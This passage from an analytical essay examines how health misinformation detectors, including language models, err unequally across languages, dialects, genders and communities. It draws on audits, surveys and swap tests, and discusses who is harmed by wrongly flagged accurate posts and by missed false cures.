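The researchers also tested a risk score that combined expert ratings with Phi-4's performance on six of the videos. Phi-4 extracted no claims from an accurate video about recovering from obsessive-compulsive disorder. The scoring rules treat such a failure as a danger sign, so the video was rated high risk. Farid and colleagues see the rule as a safeguard, because the video would go to an expert. If a platform acted on the score without that review, the video would be a false positive caused entirely by the model's failure to extract its claims. A video linking vaccines to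 autism was rated only a moderate risk, partly because the model could easily process its formal, scientific language.

Most of the team works in Sydney, and the needs of migrant communities in Australia motivated the paper, but the dataset contains no posts by migrants. A Bangla speaker in Sydney might mix in English words, write Bangla in Latin letters or pass on a rumour about a local clinic. The dataset's translated transcripts of mental health videos include none of this. The results are some evidence of how models handle carefully edited Bangla, a language with more than 200 million speakers. How well the models would serve Bangla speakers in Australia remains untested.

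### Posts that mix languages

Many multilingual people switch languages within a post, which linguists call code-mixing. Some write in Latin letters even when their language has its own script, which linguists call romanisation. The invented post "Doctor ne bola vaccine safe hai, tension mat lo" is Hindi mixed with English words, all in Latin letters. It means "The doctor said the vaccine is safe, don't worry."

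A language identifier could easily label this post as English, because it uses Latin letters and contains "doctor", "vaccine", "safe" and "tension". The system might then send it to a detector trained on English, which would recognise those four words and little else. The detector could flag this post because "vaccine" and "tension" appear together, or miss a false post that uses the same words.

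For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI experts who work on detecting harmful content or building language tools, mostly in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Interviewees said that data collection tools often mistook romanised and mixed-language posts for English. Other tools could not distinguish Tamil mixed with English from Kannada mixed with English, or Arabic from Persian and Urdu, which use similar scripts. Human review can fail too. One industry practitioner said their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they did not understand.

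The interviewees also blamed the way models split words into pieces before processing them. The usual method keeps letter sequences that are frequent in the training data, which suits English. Tamil, Swahili and Quechua build long words from many meaningful parts, and the method often splits these words in the wrong place. This could matter for health claims. In Turkish, which builds words in a similar way, "Aşı otizme yol açar" means that the vaccine causes autism, and "Aşı otizme yol açmaz" means that it does not. Only the ending of the last word differs. A model with plenty of Turkish training data will probably learn this difference, but a model for a language with little data may not learn the equivalent.

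These interviews concern harmful content in general, especially hate speech, and provide no error rates. They are good evidence that such failures happen in practice, but they don't show how often the failures affect health posts.

### Warning labels on Facebook

The campaign group Avaaz (2020) examined 104 Facebook posts about COVID-19 that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading and counted how many had no warning label. Its follow-up, *Left Behind* (2021), examined 135 posts and counted those that had been neither labelled nor removed.

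| Language | No label, 2020 | No label or removal, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 13 of 45 (29%) | 26% (US), 50% (UK and Ireland) |
| Spanish | 7 of 10 (70%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Italian | 13 of 19 (68%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| Portuguese | 7 of 14 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Arabic | 2 of 9 (22%) | not included |
| French | 1 of 7 (14%) | 15 of 26 (58%) |

The large gap between Spanish and English in 2020 is based on only ten Spanish posts. Even if those posts had been a random sample, the true share without a label could have been anywhere from about 35% to 93%. French went from the best result to one of the worst within a year, which is a good reason not to read much into any single figure. Italian is the most consistent case, with poor results both times.

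The counts measure the whole labelling process, including fact-checkers, matching software and staff, so they are not a detector's false negative rate. But a shortage of fact-checks can't explain most of the failures, because Facebook's own partners had already checked 28 of the 43 unlabelled posts in 2020. One Spanish post recommended gargling with salt water or vinegar to get rid of the virus. Facebook removed it after Avaaz reported it, but 2,611 copies stayed up, most of them without a label.

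Performance in Spanish improved in 2021. Avaaz suggests this may have been because journalists and campaigners had drawn attention to Spanish-language misinformation around the US election. Its report appears to be the latest public count by language, and there seems to be no equivalent for Chinese, Vietnamese or any African language. Outsiders would now find the count harder to repeat because Avaaz relied on CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, which Meta has since shut down.

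Labels may also fail to warn readers who don't speak English. Bradshaw and McCain (2022) found in *Lost In Translation* that platforms often did not make their labels accessible to these readers. Their example is a series of Spanish tweets about the 2020 US election, not health.

### Widely spoken languages and minority communities

The difference between American and British or Irish posts in 2021 can't be due to how well a detector handles English. Avaaz attributes it to Facebook's greater attention to the US market. Leaked company documents support this explanation, although accounts of them differ. Shahid and colleagues write that 87% of Facebook's misinformation budget went to the United States, home to about 10% of its users. Erdocia and Walsh (2026), in *Understanding and Countering Dis/Misinformation from a Multilingual and Minority Language Perspective*, describe the 87% as the share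 for English-language content. If the budget was allocated by country, some of it may have helped Spanish speakers in Texas, while English speakers in Dublin got little.

A language's size worldwide is separate from its speakers' position in a particular country. Spanish has hundreds of millions of speakers and plenty of training data, so a model may read it well. Detectors can still serve Spanish speakers in the United States poorly if nobody checks the rumours that circulate among them. The same applies to Vietnamese and Chinese speakers in the United States, since fact-checkers in Hanoi or Taipei have little reason to investigate a claim about a clinic in California. Tests that use translated claims miss this problem because they measure only how well a model reads the language.

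Erdocia and Walsh argue that the resources devoted to a language matter, not how many people speak it. Irish is Ireland's first official language, and the state must spend part of its public information budget on it, but one major video platform reportedly has no Irish-speaking moderators, compared with more than 15,000 for English. Nearly all Irish speakers can read corrections in English. Polish has far more speakers worldwide, but Ireland's spending rules don't cover it, so many Polish speakers in Ireland depend on media from Poland or from their own community. In India, Santali speakers went without reliable health information during the COVID-19 pandemic. A better detector would have done little for them unless someone had also published accurate information in Santali.

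## Does the verdict change with who speaks or who is spoken about?

A detector that reads users' names or job titles may flag a health claim from one person but not the same claim, in the same words, from another. It may also catch a false rumour about one group and miss the same rumour about another. Researchers have looked for these differences mostly in political news. The closest test on medical text used exam questions.

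### Changing one detail

A swap test works like the paired dialect tests described earlier, but it changes a detail such as a name, pronoun, place or stated author. Suppose a post reads "Dr Emily Baker says the measles vaccine does not cause autism." A researcher changes the name to Dr Lakisha Washington and compares the two verdicts. The vaccine claim is accurate in both versions, so if the detector flags only one, that flag is a false positive.

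A researcher can test whether a detector treats claims about different groups equally by taking a rumour that is false for everyone and changing only the group it names. For example, the rumour that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility is false for both Black women and white women. A detector that flags it only when it names white women leaves Black women exposed to the version meant to frighten them.

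Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 accurate claims through a detector, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The detector flags 60 claims only in the man's version and 40 only in the woman's. The verdict changes for 10% of the claims, and this high flip rate shows that the detector is unstable. Claims with a man's name fare worse overall, but the net difference is only two percentage points. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can also give different verdicts on identical text. Unless the researcher measures how often that happens, they can't tell how many flips the name caused.

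The test fails when the swap changes the medical facts. Doctors advise women, but not men, to take folic acid before trying to conceive. Sickle cell disease is more common among Black Americans than among white Americans, so swapping the groups makes the claim false. Bed nets protect children from malaria in Ghana, but Norway has no malaria. A good detector should change its verdict in all these cases, so someone with medical knowledge has to check every pair. That check will remove many claims about illnesses that affect one group more than others, which are often the claims that matter most to that group.

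### Gender in six language models

Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, ran a large swap test on gender. They used LIAR, a collection of short statements that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated over a decade. They removed statements that revealed the speaker's gender or identity, which left 4,805 true statements and 3,438 false ones. They wrote each speaker's job title in three ways, such as "Congress Member", "Congressman" and "Congresswoman". Six language models judged every version true or false, in five runs.

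Switching the title from male to female changed 6.5% to 23.6% of verdicts, depending on the model. Across all three titles, the verdict varied for 9.8% of statements with Qwen-3 14B and 35.1% with Llama-3.2 3B. The net differences were much smaller because changes in opposite directions offset each other.

| Model | Share labelled false with a male title, minus share with a female title |
|---|---|
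| Gemma-3 12B | +2.3 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B | +2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2 3B | +2.2 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +0.3 points (not statistically significant) |
| Qwen-3 14B | −0.7 points |
| Phi-4 14B | −0.8 points |

Three models were harder on men, and two were very slightly harder on women. Chalehchaleh and colleagues probably go too far in attributing the flipped verdicts to gender alone, because they don't report how often each model changed its verdict when the title stayed the same. Llama-3.2 3B flipped at almost the same rate whichever two titles they compared (23.1% to 23.6%), as it would if most of the flips were random. The net differences are better evidence of gender bias, since random flips in opposite directions tend to cancel out.

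Five of the six models gave less stable verdicts on true statements than on false ones, by 1.6 to 8 points. When the verdict on a true statement flips, the model has called at least one version false, so much of this instability would appear as false positives.

GPT-4.1 Mini's verdicts depended more on whether a title specified a gender than on which gender it specified. The neutral title was the only one to produce a different verdict for 7.4% of statements, compared with 3.0% for the male title and 3.5% for the female one. Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that explicit gender terms trigger the model's safety training. Odd phrasing may also have affected the verdicts, since few people write "Male Judge".

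Some of the swaps also changed more than gender. In one published example, a former president says that everything he said on the campaign trail was accurate. GPT-4.1 Mini accepted the statement only when it was attributed to a "Former Female President". The United States has never had a female president, and the statement is about the speaker, so the new title also changes the claim being assessed.

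PolitiFact checks claims about health as well as taxes and immigration, but the study doesn't separate its results by topic. All six models are also small or inexpensive, and newer models outperform them.

### Who appears in the training data

A classifier can also learn about gender from its training examples. In the LIAR statements that Chalehchaleh and colleagues used, only 110 originally had a female job title and 452 a male one. Of the statements with female titles, 57% were false, compared with 44% of those with male titles. A classifier trained on them could learn to treat "Chairwoman" as a sign of falsehood, just as it could a dialect. Chalehchaleh and colleagues report that Sobhani and Delany had earlier found more male-associated than female-associated texts in fake news datasets, and that classifiers trained on those datasets performed better on the male-associated texts.

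In *Tracing Bias for Fairer Content-Based Misinformation Detection*, Russo, Merenda and colleagues (2025) found that the datasets they evaluated had, on average, stark gender and geographical biases. In health posts, such an imbalance could lead a detector to treat a place name such as "Lagos" as a sign of misinformation, as in the earlier example of "Tuskegee".

Russo and colleagues then changed words in the training data that signal a demographic group, and models trained on the altered data scored better on fairness. As with the balanced flu data, a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. The researchers present their work as a study of misinformation detection in general, so it is only indirect evidence about health.

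### Left-leaning and right-leaning news

*Toward Fairness in Misinformation Detection Algorithms* (Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues, 2022), an early audit at Rutgers University, compared groups of real articles by political leaning instead of swapping details. The researchers trained five kinds of classifier on about 102,000 news articles from 24 American outlets, labelling each article real or fake according to its outlet's reputation. Political leaning is not a minority status, but researchers could use the same method to compare articles from, say, Black-owned and white-owned outlets.

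The classifiers' accuracy differed by less than four percentage points between left-leaning and right-leaning articles. But the classifiers rated right-leaning articles real 16 to 25 points less often, which Park and colleagues count as bias. By their published article counts, 71% of the left-leaning articles and 39% of the right-leaning ones came from outlets labelled real, so a classifier that matched every label would have had a gap of 32 points, larger than any they measured.

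The labels themselves may have been unfair to the right. The Drudge Report supplied 18,884 of the articles, all labelled fake. Park and colleagues checked articles individually for their 2023 study and found that 11 of the 12 from that site were mostly true.

The detector in the 2023 study was right about 81.5% of left-leaning articles and 65.9% of right-leaning ones. This gap is not clear evidence of bias, because about 80% of the left-leaning articles and 64% of the right-leaning ones were mostly true. A detector that called every article true would have had almost the same gap. Neither study reports false positive and false negative rates for each side, so they don't show whether detectors treat conservatives unfairly.

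The 2022 articles were general news, with no separate results for health, and the 2023 articles covered only American politics.

### Missing tests on health claims

*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) reports the closest swap test on medical text. It tested six language models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, adding six different demographic descriptions to each patient's case. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. The most accurate model, MedGemma 27B, also changed its answers least often, in 16.0% of its comparisons. Some of the changes may have been reasonable, because a patient's age or sex can make a different diagnosis more likely. Answering an exam question is also a different task from judging whether a post is true.

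No published swap test seems to change race, disability, sexual orientation or gender identity in a health claim and record whether a detector calls it false. Chalehchaleh and colleagues list race and age as future work. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) varied the demographic identity that a model adopted and what the model was told about a headline's truth. But it measured the emotion that models attached to the headlines, and the models didn't have to decide which headlines were true.

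Some of the missing tests would be easy to write. One could compare a detector's verdicts on "Men with a cervix need cervical screening" and the same advice for "women with a cervix". The advice for men is accurate, because it applies to many transgender men, but a detector whose training data rarely included "men" and "cervix" in the same sentence might label only that version false. It would then wrongly flag advice meant for people who may already miss screening invitations.

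### Claims that are true but biased

A detector can also give the correct verdict on a claim that harms a group. In *Fairness via AI*, Dori-Hacohen, Montenegro and colleagues (2021) coined "bisinformation" for biased information, which they say can be harmful "even if strictly true". One of their examples is stating that an illness is common in a racial group without mentioning causes such as racism or unequal incomes.

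For instance, a post might say that Black Americans have type 2 diabetes more often than white Americans. The detector finds public health figures that support the claim and lets the post through. Some readers may conclude that the difference is purely genetic, but the detector's verdict would not count as a false negative. Nan's broader definition of misinformation includes misleading claims, so an annotator using it might label the post as misinformation if the rest of it encouraged that conclusion. Letting the post through would then count as a false negative.

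Other biased claims are simply false. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues mention the salt gene hypothesis, the long-debunked idea that Black Americans have high blood pressure because salt-retaining genes helped their ancestors survive the slave ships. An ordinary detector could catch this claim if it had the right evidence.

Their paper is a position paper with no measurements, but some of the same researchers later built a dataset. Salavati, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Biases towards Minoritized Populations in Medical Curricular Content via Artificial Intelligence*, had medical experts and senior medical students review more than 12,000 pages of teaching material from the University of Washington. The reviewers annotated 4,105 excerpts and counted 1,116 as biased. That count includes excerpts they were unsure about and "potentially biased" ones, which would have been acceptable with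 clear citations and adequate data.

One such excerpt said that patients of colour get skin cancer less often but can be more likely to die from it. The annotator objected that the claim had no source and treated all minority groups as one. *Towards Fairer Health Recommendations* (Butts, Emdad and colleagues, 2024) gives another example from the same data, a sentence about hormones causing hair loss in genetically susceptible "men". The annotator wanted "male" instead, along with a citation. None of these objections shows that either statement is false.

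Salavati and colleagues' best overall classifier caught 81% of the biased excerpts, but only about half of the excerpts it flagged were biased. They accept this because an expert would review every flagged excerpt. Butts and colleagues found prompted GPT models unsuitable for the task and that smaller, fine-tuned models generally did well, although newer language models may do better. Both studies covered gender, sex, race, ethnicity, age and geography. Neither tested classifiers for bias about disability or sexual orientation.

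A rule that requires citations makes sense for a textbook but would work badly on social media, where few people cite sources. Suppose a Black midwife posts that Black women in the United States die from pregnancy-related causes more often than white women. The post is accurate and could help save lives, but a classifier trained on these labels might flag it as an unsupported claim about race. Using such a classifier for moderation could silence some of the people it is supposed to protect.

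### Biased mental health claims on Twitter

Tiderman, Sanchez Mercedes and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Detecting Cascades of Biased Medical Claims on Twitter*, tried to measure how far biased claims spread. They collected more than six million tweets that mentioned both gender and mental health. One model picked out the medical claims, and another scored each claim for bias. They compared the top and bottom 10% of claims by bias score. The high-scoring claims took a median of 145 minutes to reach 100 retweets, and the low-scoring claims took 822 minutes. The most widely shared 1% of the high-scoring claims each reached at least 500 users, while the most widely shared 1% of the low-scoring claims each reached at least 40.

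These results depend on two weak models. In a check on 300 hand-labelled tweets, the model that detects medical claims had a precision of 80% but found only 12% of the claims. The 80% is probably based on just five tweets, because the scores fit a sample with about 32 claims in which the model flagged five tweets, four of them correctly. The bias model learned from only 83 biased excerpts of medical course material, and Tiderman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not validate it on social media posts.

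The comparison may also have measured something other than bias. The published example of a high-scoring tweet says that there are only two genders and blames gender dysphoria (the distress some people feel when their gender identity differs from their sex at birth) on "environmental estrogen and indoctrination". The low-scoring example describes how stress hormones in fathers alter small RNA molecules in sperm. An angry political tweet would probably spread faster than a summary of a laboratory study even if neither were biased. Tiderman and colleagues also had no data on users, so they couldn't account for differences in follower counts.

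The study describes the tweet about gender dysphoria as both incorrect and biased, so an ordinary misinformation detector might catch it. It doesn't separate such tweets from accurate but misleading ones, which a true-or-false detector would let through, so it doesn't show how widely the latter spread.

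## Who is harmed by false positives and by false negatives?

A health post involves its writer, its readers and often a group of people it describes, whereas a loan decision mainly affects the applicant. In 2015 the information scholar Kay Mathiesen argued that information services have obligations to people in each of these roles, and called the ideal informational justice. Neumann and colleagues applied the idea to misinformation detectors and added a fourth role for anyone who supplies evidence about a claim, such as a fact-checker, a user who reports a post or the writer of a web page that the detector retrieves.

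Surveys and studies of tweets provide evidence on who posts and reads about health, and which rumours reach them. Most claims about how detectors' errors harm these people rest on argument rather than measurement. The examples in the table are invented.

| Role | What the person is owed | Error and measure | Health example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | A chance to take part (participatory justice) | False positives; FPR by the writer's group | A detector flags a patient's accurate account of sickle cell treatment |
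| Reader | A fair share of good information (distributive justice) | False negatives; FNR by the readers' community | Spanish speakers keep seeing a claim that cinnamon tea can replace insulin |
| Person described | A fair and accurate portrayal (recognitional justice) | False negatives; FNR by the group that posts describe | A false rumour that refugees started a measles outbreak stays up |
| Supplier of evidence | Credit for what they know (epistemic justice) | Relevant evidence left out; share of it that the search finds, by community | The system ignores a fact-check by a Latino community group |

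One person can hold several of these roles. A woman with HIV might post, correctly, that effective treatment keeps her from passing the virus to her partner. If a detector flags the post, she is harmed as its writer, because she loses readers, and as one of the people it describes, because she sees the platform label a true statement about her as false.

Reporting posts takes effort too. Neumann and colleagues point out that a group's members have to report more hate speech when more of it circulates about them. The same would apply to health rumours. If the platform gave the group's reports less weight than other people's, it would also wrong its members as sources of evidence.

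Measuring only one kind of error can hide harm. In hate speech tests, Sabadin and colleagues found that if researchers report only false positives, a language that a system handles very badly can appear to be the most fairly treated. A system that detects hardly any harmful content in a language may flag very little in that language, so it produces few false positives but leaves readers unprotected.

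### When a detector flags accurate advice

Suppose a clinic in Minneapolis posts in Somali that the measles vaccine does not cause autism and that children can get it free on Saturday. A detector flags the post because it resembles the rumour it corrects. If the platform shows flagged posts to fewer people, some parents never learn about the free vaccine. Others see the post labelled as false.

Neumann and colleagues cite research showing that warning labels make a post less credible. That research used fake news, so it doesn't directly show how labels affect accurate advice. But readers can't tell that a label is mistaken unless they already know the facts, so labels probably make accurate advice less credible too.

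The later effects of false positives are assumptions. Nobody seems to have counted how many parents miss a vaccination because a platform hid a clinic's post. Neumann and colleagues assume that frequent wrongful labels also damage the writer's reputation among friends and followers. Nan argues that false positives can suppress sound health information and erode trust, but does not measure either effect. A loss of trust would be hard to attribute to false positives. The health policy research organisation KFF (2026) reports large declines in trust in US federal health agencies from 2020 to early 2026, but much else changed in that period.

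People who post more about health face this risk more often. *Racial and Ethnic Digital Divides in Posting COVID-19 Content on Social Media* (Campos-Castillo and Laestadius, 2020) analysed a March 2020 survey of 10,510 US adults. About 39% said they had shared information about the coronavirus on social media. After adjustment for income, education, mental health and other factors, the odds of having posted were 66% higher for Latino adults and 29% higher for Black adults than for white adults.

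If 36% of white adults had posted, which fits the overall figure, these odds would mean that about 48% of Latino adults and 42% of Black adults had posted. If everyone who posted wrote the same number of accurate posts, a detector with the same false positive rate for every group would still have wrongly flagged about a third more posts per Latino adult than per white adult. But the survey covers one week at the start of the pandemic, and it didn't measure how often people posted or whether what they shared was true.

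### When a false cure stays up

If a detector misses the Spanish post about cinnamon tea, a man with diabetes who reads it may stop taking insulin, especially if he has no doctor to ask and no insurance to cover its high cost. Stopping insulin can kill someone with type 1 diabetes within days.

Many people who look for health advice online have similar trouble getting care. In a May 2026 survey of 2,480 US adults, KFF (2026) found that 31% used social media for health information at least monthly. The share was 42% among Hispanic adults, 39% among Black adults and 40% among people with incomes of $40,000 or less. KFF also asked everyone who used social media for health information why they did so. Lacking a regular provider, or being unable to afford one, was a major reason for 29% of Hispanic users, 23% of Black users and 12% of white users. Among uninsured users it was 32%. Only 36% of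 all users said they checked what they read with a health professional every time or most of the time.

The margins of error are six or seven percentage points for Black and Hispanic adults as a whole, and larger for the users among them. KFF conducted 73 of the interviews in Spanish and the rest in English, so the survey misses people who speak neither language, and detectors may work worst for them.

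A better misinformation detector on a social media platform would protect people only on that platform, and wouldn't check what a separate chatbot tells them. In the same survey, 29% of adults used AI chatbots for health advice at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Hispanic adults were again more likely than white adults to do so.

Belief in false claims also seems to depend on access to care. KFF's *People Without a Trusted Health Care Provider* (2026) reports that people without such a provider were more likely to believe, or lean towards believing, several vaccine myths, as were people who frequently used social media or AI for health information. These associations may not be causal. Someone who already distrusts medicine may avoid doctors, spend more time on anti-vaccine pages and believe the myths, regardless of what a detector catches.

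Detecting a false claim late may do almost as much harm as missing it. According to KFF's *Correcting False Health Claims and Navigating AI-Generated Information* (2026), corrections can make people's beliefs more accurate, but their effect may depend on reaching people before a claim has spread widely. If fact-checkers take a week longer to reach a rumour in Spanish than one in English, Spanish speakers lose some of the benefit even when both rumours are eventually labelled.

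False rumours can lead to violence against the people they describe. Neumann and colleagues mention people in India whom a mob murdered after WhatsApp rumours wrongly portrayed them as a threat. Those rumours were not about health, and because WhatsApp encrypts private messages, the murders are an example of harm from a false rumour rather than from a detector's mistake.

### Has health misinformation targeted particular groups?

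The best evidence of targeting concerns Black Americans and COVID-19 vaccines. *The Polyvocality of Online COVID-19 Vaccine Narratives that Invoke Medical Racism* (Diamond, Batan et al., 2022) examined tweets that mentioned both vaccines and Tuskegee. It describes a 2021 film by Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine organisation, that mixed real cases of medical racism with vaccine misinformation. A Black doctor reported that two of the organisation's supporters had handed out anti-vaccine flyers about medical racism at an African arts festival in Brooklyn.

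Before the pandemic, the most vocal group in this discussion on Twitter was politically conservative accounts that distrusted vaccines, none of which publicly identified as Black. The researchers also marked 45 of the 538 accounts they studied as suspicious, for example because they posted the same thing repeatedly, and 82% of those 45 spread distrust of vaccines. The study shows that some people tried to exploit Black Americans' fears, but it can't show how many Black Americans saw the tweets.

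Vaccine misinformation in Black communities came from both outside and inside them. First Draft, a non-profit that studied misinformation, traced two rumours in *COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation and Narratives Surrounding Black Communities on Social Media* (2021). The claim that vaccinated people "shed" something that harms women's reproductive health began among white anti-vaccine activists, and Black influencers then passed it on. The idea that Black people would get an inferior vaccine began in Black online conversations, by First Draft's account. A detector trained on rumours from the wider anti-vaccine movement would have been more likely to catch the first rumour than the second.

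Rumours can also start with a real event. The Black baseball star Hank Aaron died in January 2021, about two weeks after he was vaccinated in public to encourage others. *Spread of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation in the Ninth Inning* examined 436 tweets from a keyword search about his death and found vaccine misinformation in 244. Several well-known Black celebrities had spread or interacted with such posts, or had a history of posting vaccine misinformation. Their followers would have seen these posts from someone they admired, without any campaign by outsiders.

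Evidence about other groups is more limited. Chen and colleagues cite a study as showing that campaigns disproportionately target people of colour because of gaps in media literacy. But the finding they describe, that people with less media literacy accept more COVID-19 misinformation, doesn't show whom the campaigns targeted.

Fair treatment of readers is harder to define when misinformation campaigns target particular communities. Suppose two communities each see 1,000 health posts, of which 50 are misinformation in the first community and 100 in the second, which a campaign has targeted. A detector that catches 80% of the misinformation in both has equal false negative rates, but it leaves 10 false posts in the first community and 20 in the second. To leave only 10 in the targeted community, it would have to catch 90% there. Neumann and colleagues note that distributive justice requires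 people to agree on what is being distributed and by what rule. Here the choice is between equal detection rates and equal exposure to misinformation.

### Do unequal errors make anyone ill?

No published study appears to link a gap in a detector's error rates to a difference in vaccination, treatment or illness. Neumann and colleagues analysed only the system's predictions and left later effects for others to study. In *Disparities by design*, Schirmer, Walter and Horvát (2025) write that far too little is known about how AI may be worsening inequalities. They add that misinformation research often treats income and education as background variables.

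Vaccination surveys alone can't show how detection errors affected people's willingness to get vaccinated. Diamond and colleagues cite polls in which the share of Black Americans planning to get a COVID-19 vaccine rose from 42% in November 2020 to 61% in March 2021, while the share of white Americans rose from 61% to 69%. Over the whole pandemic period, distrustful tweets in the Tuskegee discussion outnumbered pro-vaccine ones by 1.5 to 1. Black Americans' intentions improved quickly despite a lot of misinformation aimed at them. Outreach and seeing others vaccinated may have mattered more than anything platforms caught or missed, or better detection might have made the rise even faster.

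### Posts that express mistrust

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied 399 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee without treating the disease, even after penicillin became widely available. The researchers did not infect the men, and the study did not involve vaccines. *Medical Mistrust* (2025), a concept analysis, presents mistrust among minority groups as a response to past and present mistreatment, and cites research that describes it as a form of self-preservation. A post can express this mistrust without making a false claim.

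Three invented posts show what a detector has to distinguish:

- "They left Black men with syphilis untreated at Tuskegee, so I'm waiting before I take this vaccine."
- "At Tuskegee they gave Black men syphilis and called it a vaccine."
- "Nobody at Tuskegee got syphilis from a vaccine. Doctors withheld penicillin."

The first gives an accurate reason for a personal decision, the second is false, and the third corrects it. All three contain "Tuskegee", "syphilis" and "vaccine", so a detector that relies on those words can't tell them apart. Suppose annotators labelled every distrustful tweet in the Tuskegee discussion as misinformation. At 1.5 distrustful tweets for each supportive one, a detector that had learned only this ratio would give every tweet a score of 0.6 and, with a threshold of 0.5, flag them all, including the corrections.

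Diamond and colleagues found that most distrustful users got the history wrong, usually by saying that researchers had infected the men. A detector that flagged those tweets would often be right. But Diamond and colleagues argue that some inaccurate messages rest on reasonable historical suspicion and should not be called disinformation. They also read an account's other tweets to tell sincere fear from exploitation, while a detector given only one post has just its wording to go on. They conclude that many automated systems would miss such subtleties, but they didn't test any.

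Even careful readers can find posts hard to label. Diamond and colleagues' examples of disinformation include tweets that blamed the CDC and the World Health Organization (WHO) for the Tuskegee syphilis study and accused both of genocide. The CDC did take over the study in its later years and decided in 1969 to continue it. An annotator would have to separate the CDC's real involvement from the accusation about the WHO.

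The definition of misinformation also affects the result. *Evaluating the Influence of Role-Playing Prompts on ChatGPT's Misinformation Detection Accuracy* counted a tweet as misinformation if it made a claim that opposed the official position of bodies such as the CDC, so a tweet that correctly disputed the CDC's position would still count. *Investigating Online Discussions About Cancer Screening on Twitter* used a narrower definition for tweets about Dutch screening programmes. A tweet had to make a specific claim that contradicted the scientific consensus and offered no evidence. Criticism alone did not count, because scientists disagree about the benefits of screening. Coders still marked 266 of 679 informative tweets (39%) as potential misinformation.

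Classifiers can use separate labels for mistrust and criticism. *Exploring Political Mistrust in Pandemic Risk Communication* describes a classifier trained to recognise mistrust in social media messages to Finland's public health institute, which found it in 42.3% of them. *A Counterfactual Graph Approach to Oppositional Narrative Analysis* (2026) tests a classifier on 5,000 English Telegram messages about COVID-19, divided into those that allege a conspiracy and those that only criticise mainstream views. Both classifiers could help a platform avoid treating all criticism as misinformation, but their labels don't show whether a message is true. A classifier that treated every alleged conspiracy as false could flag an accurate account of the Tuskegee study, in which officials deceived their patients for decades.

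No published test seems to measure how often misinformation detectors flag accurate posts about medical racism. If detectors often do, and platforms hide those posts, health agencies would be harmed too, because they would miss fears they need to address. Diamond and colleagues advise agencies to listen to these conversations, including the speakers who have the facts wrong, so that they can respond to the fears people actually have.

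### When a flag does less

Some platforms have made the consequences of a flag milder, as Meta did in the United States when it switched to Community Notes. One could argue that wrongful flags therefore matter less, and a common reply is that missed misinformation now matters more. We can test both arguments with the earlier dialect example, assuming that every post would otherwise get the same number of views. In that example, the false positive rates were 2% for SAE and 6% for AAE, and the false negative rates were 20% for SAE and 30% for AAE.

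| What a flag does | Views of accurate posts lost (SAE / AAE) | Views of misinformation remaining (SAE / AAE) |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the post | 2% / 6% | 20% / 30% |
| Halves its reach | 1% / 3% | 60% / 65% |
| Cuts its reach by a tenth | 0.2% / 0.6% | 92% / 93% |

The objection is right about wrongful flags, since AAE writers lose far fewer views to them when flags have little effect. The reply is only partly right. Readers of both dialects see much more misinformation, but hardly any of it is due to the detector's misses, because catching a post now has little effect. The gap between the groups shrinks from ten points to one. Even when exposure is equal, misinformation can harm one group more, since a false cure is more dangerous to someone who has no doctor to ask.

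Meta still removes posts that promote bleach as a cure, even in the United States. If its detectors miss more of these posts in one language than in another, speakers of the first language get less protection from them.

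## Which remedies reduce the gap, and what do they cost?

Researchers have tested most remedies for unequal error rates on toxic-language detectors, which judge tone instead of truth. The main test on misinformation is the retraining in *DIA-HARM*, after which detectors often missed less misinformation only because they flagged accurate texts more often. Developers of health misinformation detectors therefore have to guess which toxic-language results would apply to their own systems, and many of those results are small.

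### Better labels

The cheapest remedy is to add a line to the annotators' instructions. When Sap and colleagues told workers that a tweet was probably in African American English (AAE), fewer of them said it could offend someone. The line had less effect on whether workers were offended themselves. Without it, workers rated the AAE tweets personally offensive 26.9% of the time. The figure was 23.2% for workers told the dialect (not a statistically significant change) and 18.0% for those asked to consider the writer's likely race.

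For health claims, the instructions to annotators would probably have to explain some of the dialect's grammar as well as name the dialect. An annotator who is told that "That vaccine don't give nobody autism" is AAE still has to know that the two negatives reinforce each other. Such instructions may be the wrong remedy when a language model does the labelling, since Okpala and Cheng found that telling models the dialect made their labels harsher.

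Detailed instructions for annotators take time. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) reports that two annotators who labelled toxic language without written criteria took 4 and 4.5 hours and rated their confidence at 2 and 3 out of 5. One of them found much of the African American English (AAE) hard to understand. Two annotators with criteria spent 5 hours in training and another 7 or 8 hours labelling, about three times as long in total, and rated their confidence at 4.5 and 4. It is unclear whether their labels were more accurate, and the most confident annotator had already studied AAE.

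Developers can instead recruit annotators from the community. *Variationist* (2024) found that Black annotators associated a reclaimed racial slur with hate less than most other annotators did. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A detector trained on those people's labels would learn to wrongly flag Black users' posts and to miss abuse aimed at them.

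Members of a community don't all agree. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), annotators from inside and outside the community labelled emotions in tweets, and their agreement was low (0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) argues that dividing annotators into insiders and outsiders hides disagreement within a community about reclaimed slurs. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found a mild tendency, though not in every group, for annotators to rate hate against their own group more severely than other annotators did.

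Annotators can also be hard to find. *AfriHate* (2025) could not hire annotators for African languages on the usual crowdsourcing sites, so it recruited and trained native speakers, and collected three or four labels for most tweets. Someone who understands a post perfectly may still not know whether its health claim is true. A community member could restate the claim in plain language for a clinician to judge. This would roughly double the labelling work, and nobody seems to have tested it.

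### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

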